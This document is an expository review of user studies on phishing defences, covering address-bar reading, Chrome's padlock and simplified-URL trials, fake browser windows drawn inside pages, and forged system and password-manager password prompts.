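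The gaze recordings help explain why highlighting the domain did so little. Without highlighting, people judging a fake site looked mostly at the far left of the address bar, where the padlock and the start of the address appear. Highlighting made them look more at the domain, but many still didn't know what to conclude from it.

### Reading an address without a page

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, tested whether people misread addresses even without a page to distract them. They gave 94 people a list of bare addresses and asked which website each one led to. The researchers accepted the domain, the name of the organisation that controlled it, or a remark that the address was malicious.

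Participants identified 93% of the real addresses but only 40% of the disguised ones. Their success depended heavily on the disguise:

| Disguise | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | twittter.com | 70% |
| Letters from another alphabet | "paypal" with Greek letters in place of the p's | 53% |
| Familiar name after the slash | connection22.co/facebook.com | 40% |
| Number in place of a name | 127.0.0.1 | 35% |
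| Familiar address at the start | bofa.com.sign-in.info | 31% |
| Very long host name | www.facebook.com, then a long string of random characters before the real domain | 26% |

People did best against the first two disguises, which a person can spot by looking carefully, without knowing how addresses work, and worst when they had to know which part of the address identifies the site.

The 93% for real addresses is weak evidence that participants could read a web address, because someone who just looks for a familiar company name will get nearly every real address right. That person will also fall for any fake that contains the name. Most participants seem to have worked this way, as 73% mainly answered with the name of an organisation. The 16% who mainly gave a domain were somewhat more accurate. Yet 97% of participants said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a web address.

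Some participants saw the addresses with the aids that browsers provide, such as highlighting and the removal of misleading text before an "@" sign. They identified 61% of the addresses, real and disguised, while participants without the aids identified 56%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039) but small.

Reynolds and colleagues compare their own figure of 38.9% with the Google login survey, in which 85% of people were fooled. The 38.9% seems to be the error rate for all addresses, including real ones, among people who had the browser aids. For the trick used in the survey, a familiar address at the start, their participants were wrong 69% of the time. The page shown in the survey may account for some of the gap between 69% and 85%, although the questions and scoring also differed. Participants were usually wrong about this trick even when the address was the only thing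 to look at, so inattention cannot be the main explanation.

### Chrome's trial of hiding the full address

In August 2020 Google announced a trial in which Chrome would hide everything in the address bar except the domain name. In an example from WeLiveSecurity (2020), someone reading an article would see only "welivesecurity.com" and could reveal the rest by hovering over the address bar. According to 9to5Google (2020), Google's reasons included a study in which a misleading brand name later in the address fooled more than 60% of people.

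Google planned to include randomly chosen desktop users of Chrome 86 in the trial. Reports differ on how far it spread, and 9to5Google later wrote that the shorter address display never reached Chrome's stable version. The developers deleted the experiment in June 2021. Chromium's *Delete simplified domain experiment* gives the reason that the trial "didn't move relevant security metrics". The note does not name the metrics or give figures, so outsiders cannot tell how small an effect the trial could have detected.

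Many users had also disliked the change. The Record's *Google abandons experiment to show simplified domain URLs in Chrome* quoted a complaint that every page now felt like the home page. gHacks' *Google ends Simplified URL experiment in Chrome* (2021) pointed out that the full address is useful on sites such as Blogger, where many people publish under one service. Google found no sign that the shorter address prevented phishing, a benefit that might have justified these drawbacks.

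The result fits the earlier survey, in which one of the six formats showed only tinyurl.com. People who saw that format were more likely to say the site seemed unsafe, but they were not significantly less comfortable logging in. A shorter address saves people from having to pick out the domain, but it doesn't help those who never look at the address, who trust the page despite seeing an unfamiliar domain, or who mistake a look-alike domain for the real one.

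### What people thought the padlock meant

Google tried to make Chrome's padlock clearer before dropping it. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's indicators, then tested forty icons and seven short labels on thousands more. Chrome adopted the three indicators they selected, including a redesigned padlock, in 2016.

The padlock was still widely misunderstood in 2021, when von Zezschwitz and colleagues surveyed 1,880 people and found that only 11% knew precisely what it meant. In a later British study, *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, Carroll put the share at 5%. These figures are low partly because the test was strict, since a person can misdescribe encryption and still avoid fraudulent shops.

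When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people to judge how trustworthy an unfamiliar online shop was, between 23% and 44% mentioned the padlock. Those who did said they would be put off buying if it were missing. The padlock therefore influenced a substantial minority of people, which would have been useful if fraudulent shops had lacked one.

The lock icon may once have been a rough sign that a site was trustworthy. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) notes that only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013. Both honest and fraudulent sites then adopted encryption. In their slides, von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite the security firm PhishLabs' finding that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used certificates.

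A rough calculation shows how little the padlock could tell people by then. Suppose that 95% of genuine pages and 83% of phishing pages have one. Seeing a padlock then multiplies the odds that a page is genuine by

0.95 / 0.83 ≈ 1.14.

The presence of a padlock is barely useful for judging whether a page is fraudulent. A missing padlock is more informative, because it multiplies the odds of fraud by about 3.4 (0.17 / 0.05), but that advantage disappeared as nearly all phishing sites adopted HTTPS.

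Google first tried a neutral icon on some users in 2021. According to the Chromium Blog, these users opened the site-information panel more often and did not express confusion. In Chrome 117, Google replaced the padlock with an icon that looks like a pair of sliders, a common symbol for settings. Google chose this icon partly because it does not suggest that a site is trustworthy. The padlock remained inside the panel as a label for the connection's details. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock had never done anything, Google planned to remove it altogether.

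This change removed a misleading reassurance, but no one has published data on whether fewer people then fell for phishing. Neither Chrome's "Not secure" label nor its 2026 permission prompt appears on a phishing page that uses HTTPS. Visitors still have to detect the fraud from the address unless Chrome has identified the page as dangerous.

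## A fake browser window drawn inside the page, 2007

In a picture-in-picture attack, a web page draws a fake browser window that can show a bank's genuine address. Advice about reading the address doesn't cover this case because it relies on the browser having supplied the address. In September 2006, Jackson and colleagues tested how many people would accept such a window, and they published the results in 2007.

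### Three groups and twelve sites

A recruiting service at Microsoft Research found the 27 participants and told them only that the study was about online banking. Their average age was 47, and most had used financial websites before. They first logged in to the genuine PayPal and Bank of the West sites with details the researchers gave them. This let them see what the sites looked like and whether the address bar turned green, which was how Internet Explorer 7 marked an EV certificate.

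The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group never saw the green bar. The untrained group saw it on the genuine sites but got no explanation. The trained group also saw it, after reading the parts of Internet Explorer's help file about EV certificates and the browser's phishing filter.

Everyone then opened 12 numbered links in random order and judged whether each site was real or a "spoof". Some links led to genuine pages, including a confusing PayPal page that asked for a password but no username. Others led to look-alike domains, a page the phishing filter blocked, and three fake windows. Because the participants knew they were looking for fakes, the researchers treated the results as an upper limit on how well the browser's indicators work.

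### What the imitation browser could do

Jackson and colleagues wrote an imitation of Internet Explorer in JavaScript, the language web pages use for interactive features. It had a realistic address bar and a padlock that opened false certificate details when clicked. Its phishing filter showed that the site was not suspicious. Participants could follow links in the fake window, drag it and close it.

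Participants could not drag a fake window past the edge of the page or maximise it. Right-clicking did nothing useful, and the more advanced parts of the certificate display did not work. The real browser window, with its own address bar, remained on the screen around the fake one. One of the three fake windows had a silver frame that matched the computer's colour scheme, while the other two had blue frames that did not.

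Ye, Smith and Anthony (2005), in *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, had already built fake browsers with working buttons, menus and certificate windows. Whenever an obvious method of imitation failed, they found another that worked. They considered requiring every window to keep its real address bar, but rejected the rule partly because a page could still draw a picture of a window. Internet Explorer 7 later adopted that rule, but fake windows drawn inside the page still worked.

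### How many people accepted the fakes

| Page | Judged genuine |
|---|---|
| Fake window, matching colours | 63% |
| Fake window, mismatched colours | 63% |
| Look-alike domain, no warning | 48% |
| Look-alike domain, yellow "suspicious" warning | 11% |
| Page blocked by the phishing filter | 0% |

The 63% figure for a single fake window represents 17 of the 27 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 78%. The researchers described the fake windows as just as effective as the look-alike domains, which is a fair reading of a 15-point gap in such a small sample.

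The yellow warning seems to have helped a lot, and the people who accepted a page despite it said they had not noticed it. But some of the difference between look-alikes with and without a warning may come from the names they imitated. The ones with a warning imitated PayPal (paypai.com and paypa1.com), which 16 of the participants had used, while the ones without a warning imitated Bank of the West, which none of them had heard of before the study.

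### What the green bar and the help file did

The untrained group did about as well as the control group on every task, and none of its members mentioned using the colour of the address bar. Four people in the trained group mentioned it, but the group was no better at catching fakes.

The people who had read the help file were more trusting in general. They were more likely than the other two groups to accept the confusing PayPal page, which was genuine (p = 0.031 and 0.032). They were also more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows (p = 0.042), though the difference from the untrained group just missed significance (p = 0.051). Several of them had focused on the passage about phishing warnings and expected a warning on every fraudulent page. When none appeared, they assumed the page was safe and ignored the missing green bar.

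Those p-values are weak evidence because the study had three small groups and seven kinds of page, and about one comparison in twenty should come out significant by chance.

 

The explanation is still plausible, because participants gave it themselves. The researchers planned a follow-up with training on EV certificates only.

### The three people who rejected every fake window

Only three of the 27 participants rejected all three fake windows, and none of them did so by recognising a fake address bar on sight.

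Two of them tried to use browser features, including the right-click menu and the advanced part of the certificate display. When these did not work, they concluded that the site was fraudulent. This was good practice, but it succeeded because the imitation was incomplete. A page can show its own menu in response to a right-click, so a more patient attacker could have passed the same test.

The other person refused to accept any pop-up window as legitimate. Rejecting every pop-up takes no skill and works against any fake window, however well drawn, but it also means rejecting the genuine sites in the study that opened in new windows.

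In his bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Web eID Authentication Window Spoofing Proof-of-Concept*, Kasenurm (2025) writes that only three of the 27 participants could identify a picture-in-picture attack. This is too harsh, because if 63% of the judgements on all three windows were wrong, the other 24 still rejected about three in ten of the fake windows they saw.

### Clues that went unused

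A careful person could have spotted these windows by their blue frames, which clashed with the silver ones around them. Yet people accepted the mismatched windows exactly as often as the matching one, and most participants struggled to see the difference even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Jackson and colleagues suggested that people might have learned to disregard odd-looking windows from using programs such as iTunes, which had their own styling.

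The title bars held a subtler clue. Windows XP gives a bright title bar only to the window in use. To type into the fake window, a person had to be using the real one around it, so both looked active at once. The researchers thought this clue was too hard to remember to be much use as advice.

So the 63% mixes two kinds of failure. The address inside the fake window was a perfect copy, and reading it carefully would not have helped. But the screen as a whole contained evidence of the fraud, and most people either did not look at it or did not know how to use it.

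### An objection from a certificate authority

In January 2007 the paper came up on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for the certificate authority VeriSign, replied that the paper showed a weakness in Internet Explorer's display, not in EV certificates. He admitted that he sometimes mistook a screenshot for a real browser, but said he did not see how a browser inside a browser, opened from an email, could fool him.

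Close (2007), of Hewlett-Packard, asked whether he would still be safe if the real window were larger than the screen and the fake one filled the screen exactly. The fake would then look like an ordinary maximised window, with the real address bar out of sight. Staikos (2007), a developer of the KDE desktop, added that the attack was old and worked against any indicator, and that only an interface customised by its user might resist it. Beltzner (2007), of Mozilla, thought certificate authorities were inviting this kind of forgery by advertising the green bar.

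Hallam-Baker was right that a faked picture of a certificate is not a flaw in the certificate itself. But that distinction does little to help the person looking at the picture, because the display is the only part of a certificate that most people ever see.

His other point is much weaker now. Many sites offer a "sign in with Google" button, which opens a genuine pop-up at Google's address over a page at an unrelated address. Visitors therefore expect a second browser window, and the outer page's address doesn't help them spot a fake one. In March 2022 a security researcher using the name mr.d0x published templates for faking these pop-ups and called the technique *browser-in-the-browser*. According to HotHardware's *BITB Phishing Technique Creates An Animated Window To Steal Your Passwords*, JavaScript animations can make the fake windows interactive enough to look convincing.

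Criminals widely use fake browser windows drawn inside web pages. The Hacker News' *CTM360 Uncovers Over 3,000 Recruitment Phishing URLs* (2026) describes a fake recruitment campaign that used them to collect Google and Facebook passwords. Abdullahi's *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (2026) describes another such campaign, in which sites posing as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude stole logins for advertising accounts.

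### Why identical pixels set a limit

Suppose that a forged screen matches a genuine one pixel for pixel, and that someone has only the screen to go by. Whatever leads them to accept the genuine screen applies equally to the forgery. If they accept a share *a* of the genuine screens, they also accept a share *a* of the forged ones. They are right about *a* of the genuine screens and 1 − *a* of the forgeries, so their average accuracy over the two classes is

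(*a* + 1 − *a*) / 2 = 1/2.

This is no more accurate than a coin toss. Greater suspicion lowers *a* for genuine and forged screens alike. The same holds for a program that sees only a screenshot.

Real attacks vary in quality. Let a share *p* of forgeries be identical to genuine screens, and let the rest contain some visible flaw. A judge with perfect attention rejects every flawed forgery but still accepts a share *a* of the identical ones. This judge is right about *a* of the genuine screens and 1 − *pa* of the forgeries, which gives an average of

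(*a* + 1 − *pa*) / 2 = (1 + *a*(1 − *p*)) / 2.

The average is highest when the judge accepts every screen that looks right (*a* = 1), where it equals 1 − *p*/2. With *p* = 0.8, the possibilities are:

| Flawless-looking screens accepted | Right about genuine | Right about forged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Half | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 60% |

A perfectly attentive person would score only ten points higher here than someone who guessed. If *p* were 0.1, the difference would be 45 points, so the value of teaching people to look harder depends on how good the forgeries are.

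The calculation assumes that forgers copy each type of genuine screen in proportion to how often it occurs. If they copy only one type, a user can reject every screen of that type, as the participant who distrusted pop-ups did. If one in ten genuine sites uses a pop-up, rejecting all pop-ups gives 90% accuracy on genuine sites and 100% on fake windows, an average of 95%. If half of genuine sites use one, the average falls to 75%.

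The 63% from the experiment is not an estimate of *p*, because all three windows sat inside a visible real one and a perfect observer could have rejected them all. But a difference helps people only if they can perceive it. Ye and colleagues wrote that spoofing remains possible as long as the browser's messages and a page's content overlap in human perception. A forgery that differs from the original by a few pixels, as two v's differ from a w, can look identical to a person even though a program could easily detect the difference.

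### Testing the window by using it

The limit applies only to people who judge the window by its appearance. Interacting with the window provides new evidence, because how it responds depends on which program drew it.

The simplest way to test whether a window is real is to drag it. A real window moves past the edge of the page and over the address bar, while a fake one stops or disappears at the border. An attacker could add a missing right-click menu with more work, but could not make a fake window cross that border, because a page cannot draw outside its content area. Trying to maximise the window is a less reliable test, since some genuine pop-ups cannot be maximised either.

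Even people who know the test may not use it. Kasenurm had ten IT specialists log in to a website with their Estonian identity cards on their own computers. After a staged glitch, they had to log in again, but this time the window asking for their PIN was a fake inside the page. Eight of the ten typed the PIN. Minutes earlier, one of those eight had mentioned both the risk of a fake login window and the fact that a real one can cross the line of death. Another did not notice that the real window was in Estonian and the fake one in English.

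A test also fails if the page can intercept it. In *The Line of Death*, Lawrence recalls a version of Internet Explorer for Windows 8 that hid its address bar until the user made a certain gesture. A Microsoft tester built a fake PayPal site that caught the gesture and displayed a false address bar.

The remedy is a user action that the page never receives, such as pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, which always brings up a screen from the operating system. Security engineers call such a channel a *trusted path*, and an American government standard quoted in *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* requires that it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". Lawrence adds that these key combinations tend to confuse people and that designers often remove them.

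### Secrets the attacker does not have

Dhamija and Tygar proposed in 2005 that the browser should show a user-chosen picture behind its password box. A forger who doesn't know what the picture looks like cannot copy the display. According to a summary by CommerceNet, the picture is stored only on the user's own machine, so a phisher cannot get it from a server, whereas a SiteKey image could be fetched by relaying messages to the bank.

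Ye and colleagues used a secret that keeps changing. Their modified browser put thick borders around its windows, orange for its own messages and blue for web content, and switched all the borders between two styles at random moments. A fake window inside a page could copy the colour but not the timing. If the borders take one of two styles every half second and someone watches for five seconds, a forger has to guess ten times in a row, with a chance of

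1 / 2¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024.

In a test with 37 students, participants correctly identified 89% of trusted windows and 89% of untrusted ones when a small reference window showed the current style. However, they had just heard an explanation of the system and had been told to watch each window for five seconds, which few people would do when paying a bill.

A secret makes it possible for a person to detect a fake, but the person still has to notice when the secret is wrong or missing, and most of the SiteKey customers did not act on this. In *Look Before You Leap*, Hosfelt, Outlaw and colleagues (2020) compared secrets with an alternative for virtual-reality browsers, where a page fills the user's whole field of view. The alternative keeps the browser's logo at the user's feet or overhead at all times and moves it to eye level when the browser has a message to show. A forger cannot remove the real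 logo, so a fake one appears as an extra.

The nine participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to continue. Their ratings averaged 4.33 with the genuine logo, and 1.22 and 1.56 with the two fakes. The design they liked best relied on a secret instead, and a fake version of it fooled 44% of them. A sample of nine is too small to be conclusive, but an extra object is probably easier to notice than a missing one.

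Customised window settings can accidentally act as a secret that the attacker doesn't know. Both specialists who caught Kasenurm's fake had set up their desktops unusually, so that real windows opened at full size or in a corner. One of them had also been expecting this attack. A third specialist, whose real window also opened in a corner, noticed that the fake was in a different place but still typed his PIN.

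### Evidence from outside the page

The remaining option is to use information from outside the page's pixels. *Fidelius* (2018), a design for protecting passwords even on a compromised computer, reserves a strip of the screen for trusted messages and lights a lamp beside the display when the strip is genuine. A web page cannot draw the lamp because it is outside the screen, but the user still has to look at it.

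A card reader with its own keypad lets users enter the PIN on the reader instead of the screen and sends it straight to the card. Kasenurm recommends these readers but warns that an inexperienced person might still type the PIN into a fake PIN-entry window.

Password managers rely less on the user. They store each password with the domain it belongs to, and check that domain against the browser's current one before filling the password in. A picture of Google's address doesn't affect this check, which is why Tom's Guide's *This 'browser in browser' attack will steal your passwords* calls password managers the best defence. But a user who finds the password box empty may blame a glitch and defeat the protection by copying the password out of the manager and pasting it into the fake window.

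## Fake system and password-manager prompts, 2012 and 2025

A password manager checks the domain before it fills in a password, but people still have to type some important passwords themselves, such as the one that unlocks their computer and the *master password* that unlocks everything stored in the password manager. In two large deception studies, researchers built websites that imitated the windows where people type these passwords.

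These websites imitated software already on the person's computer, rather than a bank or a shop, which makes the address bar much less useful. A genuine request from Windows or a password manager can appear over any website, so an unfamiliar address behind it is no reason for suspicion.

### Five hundred people reviewing games

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012), in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, paid 504 people a dollar each to review three online games. They recruited them through Mechanical Turk, as Lee and Bauer later did for their banking study. Consent rules required the researchers to name their university, and people might have trusted any site it sent them to. The instructions therefore said the researchers did not control the game sites. This was true of the first two, but the researchers secretly ran the third.

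The third site said that it was preparing the game. A few seconds later, a fake window appeared over the page and asked for the username and password of the person's computer. It imitated one of three genuine windows:

- **User Account Control (UAC)**, which Windows shows before a program makes important changes to the computer. The page said the game needed Silverlight, a Microsoft add-on.
- **The Windows credential window**, which programs such as Outlook use when someone has to sign in again. The fake gave the name of the person's own browser as the program asking.
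- **The Mac password window**, which appears before someone installs software. The page said the game needed QuickTime, an Apple add-on.

Windows users saw one of the first two at random, and Mac users saw the third. In about half the cases, the window had no working button to cancel or close it.

### Checking a password without collecting it

The researchers needed to know whether people had typed their real passwords. Collecting the passwords without consent would have been unethical, and the only sure test, trying to log in to someone's computer, would have been a crime. If asked, people who had just learned of the trick might have lied out of embarrassment or fear.

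The researchers' solution was to make it safer for participants to tell the truth than to lie. The website encrypted whatever a participant typed and left it in the participant's own browser, while the key stayed on the researchers' server. The server received only the number of characters. The exit survey then told participants how many characters they had entered, explained that the password had not left their browser, and asked whether it was real. If they said no, the survey asked for permission to collect the text, since it was supposedly not a real password, which gave anyone who had lied a good reason to admit it.

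Of the 142 people who typed something, 95 said it was their real password, 94 of them when first asked. The other 47 denied it; 38 of them let the researchers collect what they had typed, and nine refused. If the nine who refused were all lying, the share of participants who gave away a real password would rise only from 19% to 21%.

### Which windows fooled people

| Imitated window | People | Gave a real password | Suspected theft |
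|---|---|---|---|
| User Account Control | 192 | 57 (30%) | 67 (35%) |
| Windows credential window | 93 | 17 (18%) | 51 (55%) |
| Mac password window | 167 | 12 (7%) | 63 (38%) |

The last column counts people who did not admit to giving a real password and ticked a box saying they thought the window was trying to steal their password. The table leaves out one group of Windows users, whom the researchers did not ask to enlarge their browser windows first. This group gave away passwords at about the same rate as the matching group that was asked, and most of its members already had the browser filling at least 80% of the screen.

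The UAC window aroused less suspicion than the credential window (p = 0.001). It also collected more passwords, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.039 before correction). One possible explanation is that the page had just given a reason for the UAC window by saying that the game needed Silverlight.

Some of the UAC versions also told people to verify that the software's publisher was Microsoft. The website had drawn the publisher's name too, so anyone who checked would have seen Microsoft. The Verisign link on the fake Bank of the West page worked similarly.

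The low figure for Macs does not show that Mac users were more careful, because Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had put more work into the Windows imitations and some Mac users turned back before seeing the password window. The paper's group sizes for its two Mac versions, 101 and 92, do not add up to its combined total of 167, so only the combined figure is usable.

Removing the cancel button made little difference. With it gone, 20% of people gave away their password, compared with 18% when it was there.

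The researchers repeated one of the UAC versions in July 2012 with 199 new participants, and 41 of them (21%; 95% confidence interval 15% to 26%) gave a real password. The rate for the same version in the first experiment was 27%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract's figure of "more than 20%" is a fair summary of the most effective versions.

Criminals may have a lower or higher success rate than the study did. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite server records from criminal fake-antivirus campaigns, in which about 5% of the computers that displayed a false virus scan installed the software. Participants in the study may have assumed that a university would not send them anywhere dangerous. But a criminal could offer a better reason to type a password than a browser game that participants were paid a dollar to review.

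### Refusing and detecting

In the repeat experiment, 158 of the 199 people kept their passwords to themselves. It would be natural to count them all as having passed the test, but most of them did not report having suspected anything wrong with the window:

| What happened | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a real password | 41 | 21% |
| Did not, and suspected theft | 63 | 32% |
| Did not, and reported no suspicion of theft | 95 | 48% |

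So 95 of the 158 people who kept their passwords (60%) seem to have been safe for some other reason. The most common reason, which 104 people ticked, was that the software might damage their computer, and 86 said they did not want to install anything new. Silverlight was a genuine Microsoft product, and nobody was really installing it, so the people worried about damage had misidentified the risk.

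Others would have entered a password if they had known the right one. In the first experiment, about half of those who explained why they had not entered one said they did not know which password to use. One participant, who did not have the computer's administrator password, wrote, "If I had known the password, I probably would have entered it".

The difference between refusing and detecting matters because those other reasons depend on the pretext. To hand over a password, a person has to believe the window, want what it offers and know the password. A failure at any of the three protects them, but only disbelief is likely to protect them next time, when the request comes with something they do want. In the repeat experiment, 136 people (the 41 and the 95) did not report suspecting theft. If a perfect pretext had persuaded every one of them, the attack would have succeeded on

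136 / 199 ≈ 68%

of participants instead of 21%. No real pretext would persuade everyone, and the 95 seem to include 11 people who typed something false, perhaps because they were suspicious. Leaving those 11 out lowers the limit to 63%. Even so, the 21% is a measure of how many people the attack robbed, and the number it fooled was probably much larger.

Of the people who refused in the first experiment, 35.3% suspected theft according to the paper's introduction, but 49% (173 of 356) did according to its results section. On either figure, at least half of those who refused did not report noticing the attack.

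The survey may also overstate how many people detected the fake window, because it included suspicion of theft in a list of possible reasons, which could have put the idea into people's heads. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked how sure people had been, only 16% to 25% of those who had withheld their passwords said they had been certain the window was fake.

### What a careful person could have seen

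Someone who knew the genuine windows well had several clues that the 2012 ones were fake. Real password windows usually fill in the person's username, but the website did not know it and left the box blank, which made many people suspicious, especially Mac users. A genuine UAC window also dims the rest of the screen. The researchers did not attempt this because a web page can dim only its own area, and they thought a partly dimmed screen would look odder than a normal one. The fake Mac window was not in the centre of the screen, where the real one appears, and some participants noticed.

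Other people caught the fake because they knew how their own computer behaved. By default, Windows asks for a password in a UAC window only when the user lacks administrator rights. One participant remembered that "when i installed silverlight before it didn't ask for a password".

A few people tested the window instead of inspecting it. One Mac user pressed the key that spreads out all the open windows and saw that the password window was only part of the browser's page. Like the fake browser windows of 2006, the fake password window could not leave the page when someone dragged it.

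These clues are real, but to use most of them, people would have to remember where a window normally appears, or whether it usually dims the screen, while trying to do something else. Some clues were also mistakes by the researchers that a more careful forger would avoid. People therefore failed partly because of inattention and partly because of a lack of knowledge, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that subtle visual cues do not work for showing that a window belongs to the operating system.

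### Why password managers draw inside the page

Most password managers are browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. An extension can have a button on the toolbar, which is part of the browser chrome. But people need their passwords at the login form, which is in the content area, so extensions commonly put their menus and messages there too, on top of the website.

*Inline Autofill Menu*, a technical guide from the password manager Bitwarden, describes how its browser extension does this. When someone clicks on a login box, the extension inserts a menu into the web page itself, next to the box. The menu is on by default. Since the page may be hostile, Bitwarden puts the menu in a compartment that the website's code cannot open. It also gives the menu's parts random names so that the site cannot easily find them, and undoes any changes to them.

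All of this protects the genuine menu from tampering, which is a serious problem, as CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) shows. In clickjacking, a website tricks someone into clicking on a real control without realising it, for instance by making a password manager's menu invisible. But a site can also draw a fake menu without touching the real one, and sealing the real menu does not prevent that.

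The security researcher Wladimir Palant had warned developers about this in *Password managers please make sure autofill is secure* (2018). He recommended putting an extension's controls in a separate frame that the website could not access, but added that the website could always remove the frame or replace it with its own. He therefore called asking for the master password in such a frame "a very bad idea", because users could not know whose frame it was.

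### A staged attack on password-manager users, 2025

In *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions*, Anliker, Lain and Capkun (2025) imitated four password managers as they look when locked and tested the imitations in a phishing simulation with 29,800 participants. They detected more than 400 installations of the password managers they were studying. More than 30% of the users with these installations entered their master password. For one product, 58% did.

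The percentages refer to the 400 or so people with a suitable password manager, a little over 1% of all participants, so at least 120 people typed a master password. A sample of about 400 makes the overall figure reasonably precise, give or take four or five percentage points.

The figure for the single product is less certain because it comes from only some of those users. If a quarter of them used that product, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 67%. People also choose their own password managers, so a difference between products could come from differences in their users as well as in the design of their prompts.

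The rate was higher than in the 2012 repeat experiment, but the participants and the request were both different, so the increase doesn't show that people had become more careless. The 2012 window prompted people to install something for a game they had little reason to care about. A password manager regularly locks itself, and its owner is used to unlocking it, so a fake request to do so needs hardly any pretext. If Bravo-Lillo and colleagues were right that many people in their study believed the window but had no wish to go on, more of them should comply with a more routine request.

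Fewer than 70% of the users withheld their master password. For the same reason, those who did may not all have recognised the fake, as some may not have wanted to unlock the manager at that moment.

It is harder to say whether a careful viewer could have caught these fakes than it was in 2012. Anliker and colleagues describe extension prompts as hard to distinguish from website content. A genuine prompt appears inside the page, where a website can draw the same shapes and words, and no observer can tell a good copy from the original if the pixels are identical. Dragging does not help either, because the real prompt is as confined to the page as the fake. Any flaws in a particular copy would come from its maker's workmanship rather than from where the prompt appears, which was the cause of the missing dimming in 2012.

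The user can still check whether the prompt is real by ignoring it and opening the password manager from its button on the browser's toolbar, where the page cannot draw. But this only works for people who already have some reason to distrust a request they have seen many times before.

### Moving the genuine prompts

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues reviewed the remedies engineers had proposed for operating systems and found a weakness in each. Separate hardware for passwords costs money and takes up space. Using a phone moves the problem to another device that criminals can attack. A secret picture fails if people accept an excuse for its absence, as the SiteKey customers may have done. People forget to press a special key combination when nothing reminds them to. In an earlier field study cited by the paper, no method of protecting website logins came close to foolproof, even though the participants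 knew researchers were testing them and had a reward for keeping their passwords safe.

The researchers suggested combining two of these methods. The user would press a protected key combination, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, and the system would then display the user's secret picture. Someone who forgot to press the keys would see no picture, which might remind them. Someone who read that the picture was temporarily unavailable could press the keys to check.

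They did not test the idea, and explained why testing it would be hard. The protection comes from habit, and habits take a long time to form. A laboratory study or short trial cannot show how people would behave after years of pressing the keys, so somebody would have to build the system into real computers first.

A good procedure for entering passwords is also of little use if legitimate programs don't follow it. Windows already had one, Ctrl+Alt+Delete, but it did not tell people to refuse all other requests for their password, and legitimate programs kept asking for passwords in ordinary windows. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore argued that operating systems should forbid programs from collecting login passwords in windows that a website can imitate, because otherwise people would get used to typing their passwords there.

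This argument about habit is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. *The Effect of Repeated Login Prompts on Phishing Susceptibility* (Snyder, Kanich and Reiter, 2016) tested a related idea in a two-month field experiment that varied how often people had to log in to websites. Logging in more often had no noticeable effect on whether they later fell for a phishing attack. However, 39.3% of the participants fell for it, and the researchers thought this high rate had probably influenced the result. The experiment also did not vary whether people typed their passwords in places that a fraudster could copy.

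Palant's advice for password managers amounts to the same remedy, since it would keep requests for the master password out of the web page. If the genuine product never asks for the master password inside a page, any such request is a sign of fraud, and it is easier to notice than a missing secret picture. But a website could still fake the request, so the rule would protect only users who had learned it. People who had spent years unlocking their password manager inside web pages would first have to stop expecting to do so.

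## Whether people can tell which program drew what they see, 2026

The advice to unlock a password manager only from the browser's toolbar helps people who can tell the toolbar from the page. Harbach and Johnson, both at Google, ran two online surveys in 2024 to measure how common that ability is, and published the results in 2026. The surveys used only genuine interfaces, some slightly altered, whereas the deception studies used forged prompts. The researchers reasoned that people who do not know where a real prompt comes from will be easier to fool with a fake one.

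### Four screenshots and a red outline

The first survey had 4,400 respondents, all American adults who used Chrome at least weekly. Of these, 2,376 answered questions about a Windows computer and 2,024 about an Android phone. The researchers tested 36 screen elements on the computer and 25 on the phone. Chrome drew most of them, but they also included a website's search box and the operating system's window for choosing a file.

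Google was studying its own browser, and the Chrome team supplied the list of security and privacy elements. The polling firm Ipsos recruited the respondents without telling them who had commissioned the survey, so that people with strong feelings about Google would not be more likely to take part.

Each person saw four screenshots, each with a short scenario, such as looking for a nearby shop on bestbuy.com. A red dotted line marked one element in each screenshot. After ten seconds, the person could move on to the question, "who is responsible for what you see in the highlighted area?" The instructions explained that this meant who had created that part of the screen, not why it was there or what had caused it to appear.

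The outline and the wait make it unlikely that many respondents answered wrongly because they didn't look. Some may have been careless or misread the question, but the rest answered wrongly because they didn't understand what they saw.

Respondents could choose Chrome, the website, their internet provider, the operating system, "other" or "I don't know". The list also included browser extensions for elements on the computer and the manufacturer for those on the phone, and people with a work or school device could choose its administrator. For password and payment elements, the list added Google Password Manager or Google Pay, and the researchers counted either that answer or Chrome as correct. Their published answer key lists only Chrome for some of these elements, but the reported percentages add up only if both answers counted.

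### Just over half right

Respondents identified the source correctly 55% of the time on the computer and 53% on the phone. The results varied widely between elements:

| Element | Drawn by | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to save a password | Chrome | 82% | 88% |
| Offer to save a payment card | Chrome | 74% | 85% |
| Search box on bestbuy.com | Website | 71% | 55% |
| Address bar | Chrome | 57% | 51% |
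| Full-page warning about a malicious site | Chrome | 48% | 54% |
| Request for the user's location | Chrome | 33% | 27% |
| Offer to install a website as an app | Chrome | 17% | 20% |
| Android's own request for location | Android | not tested | 16% |

The offer to save a password scored highest on both devices. The installation offer scored lowest on the computer, and Android's location request scored lowest on the phone.

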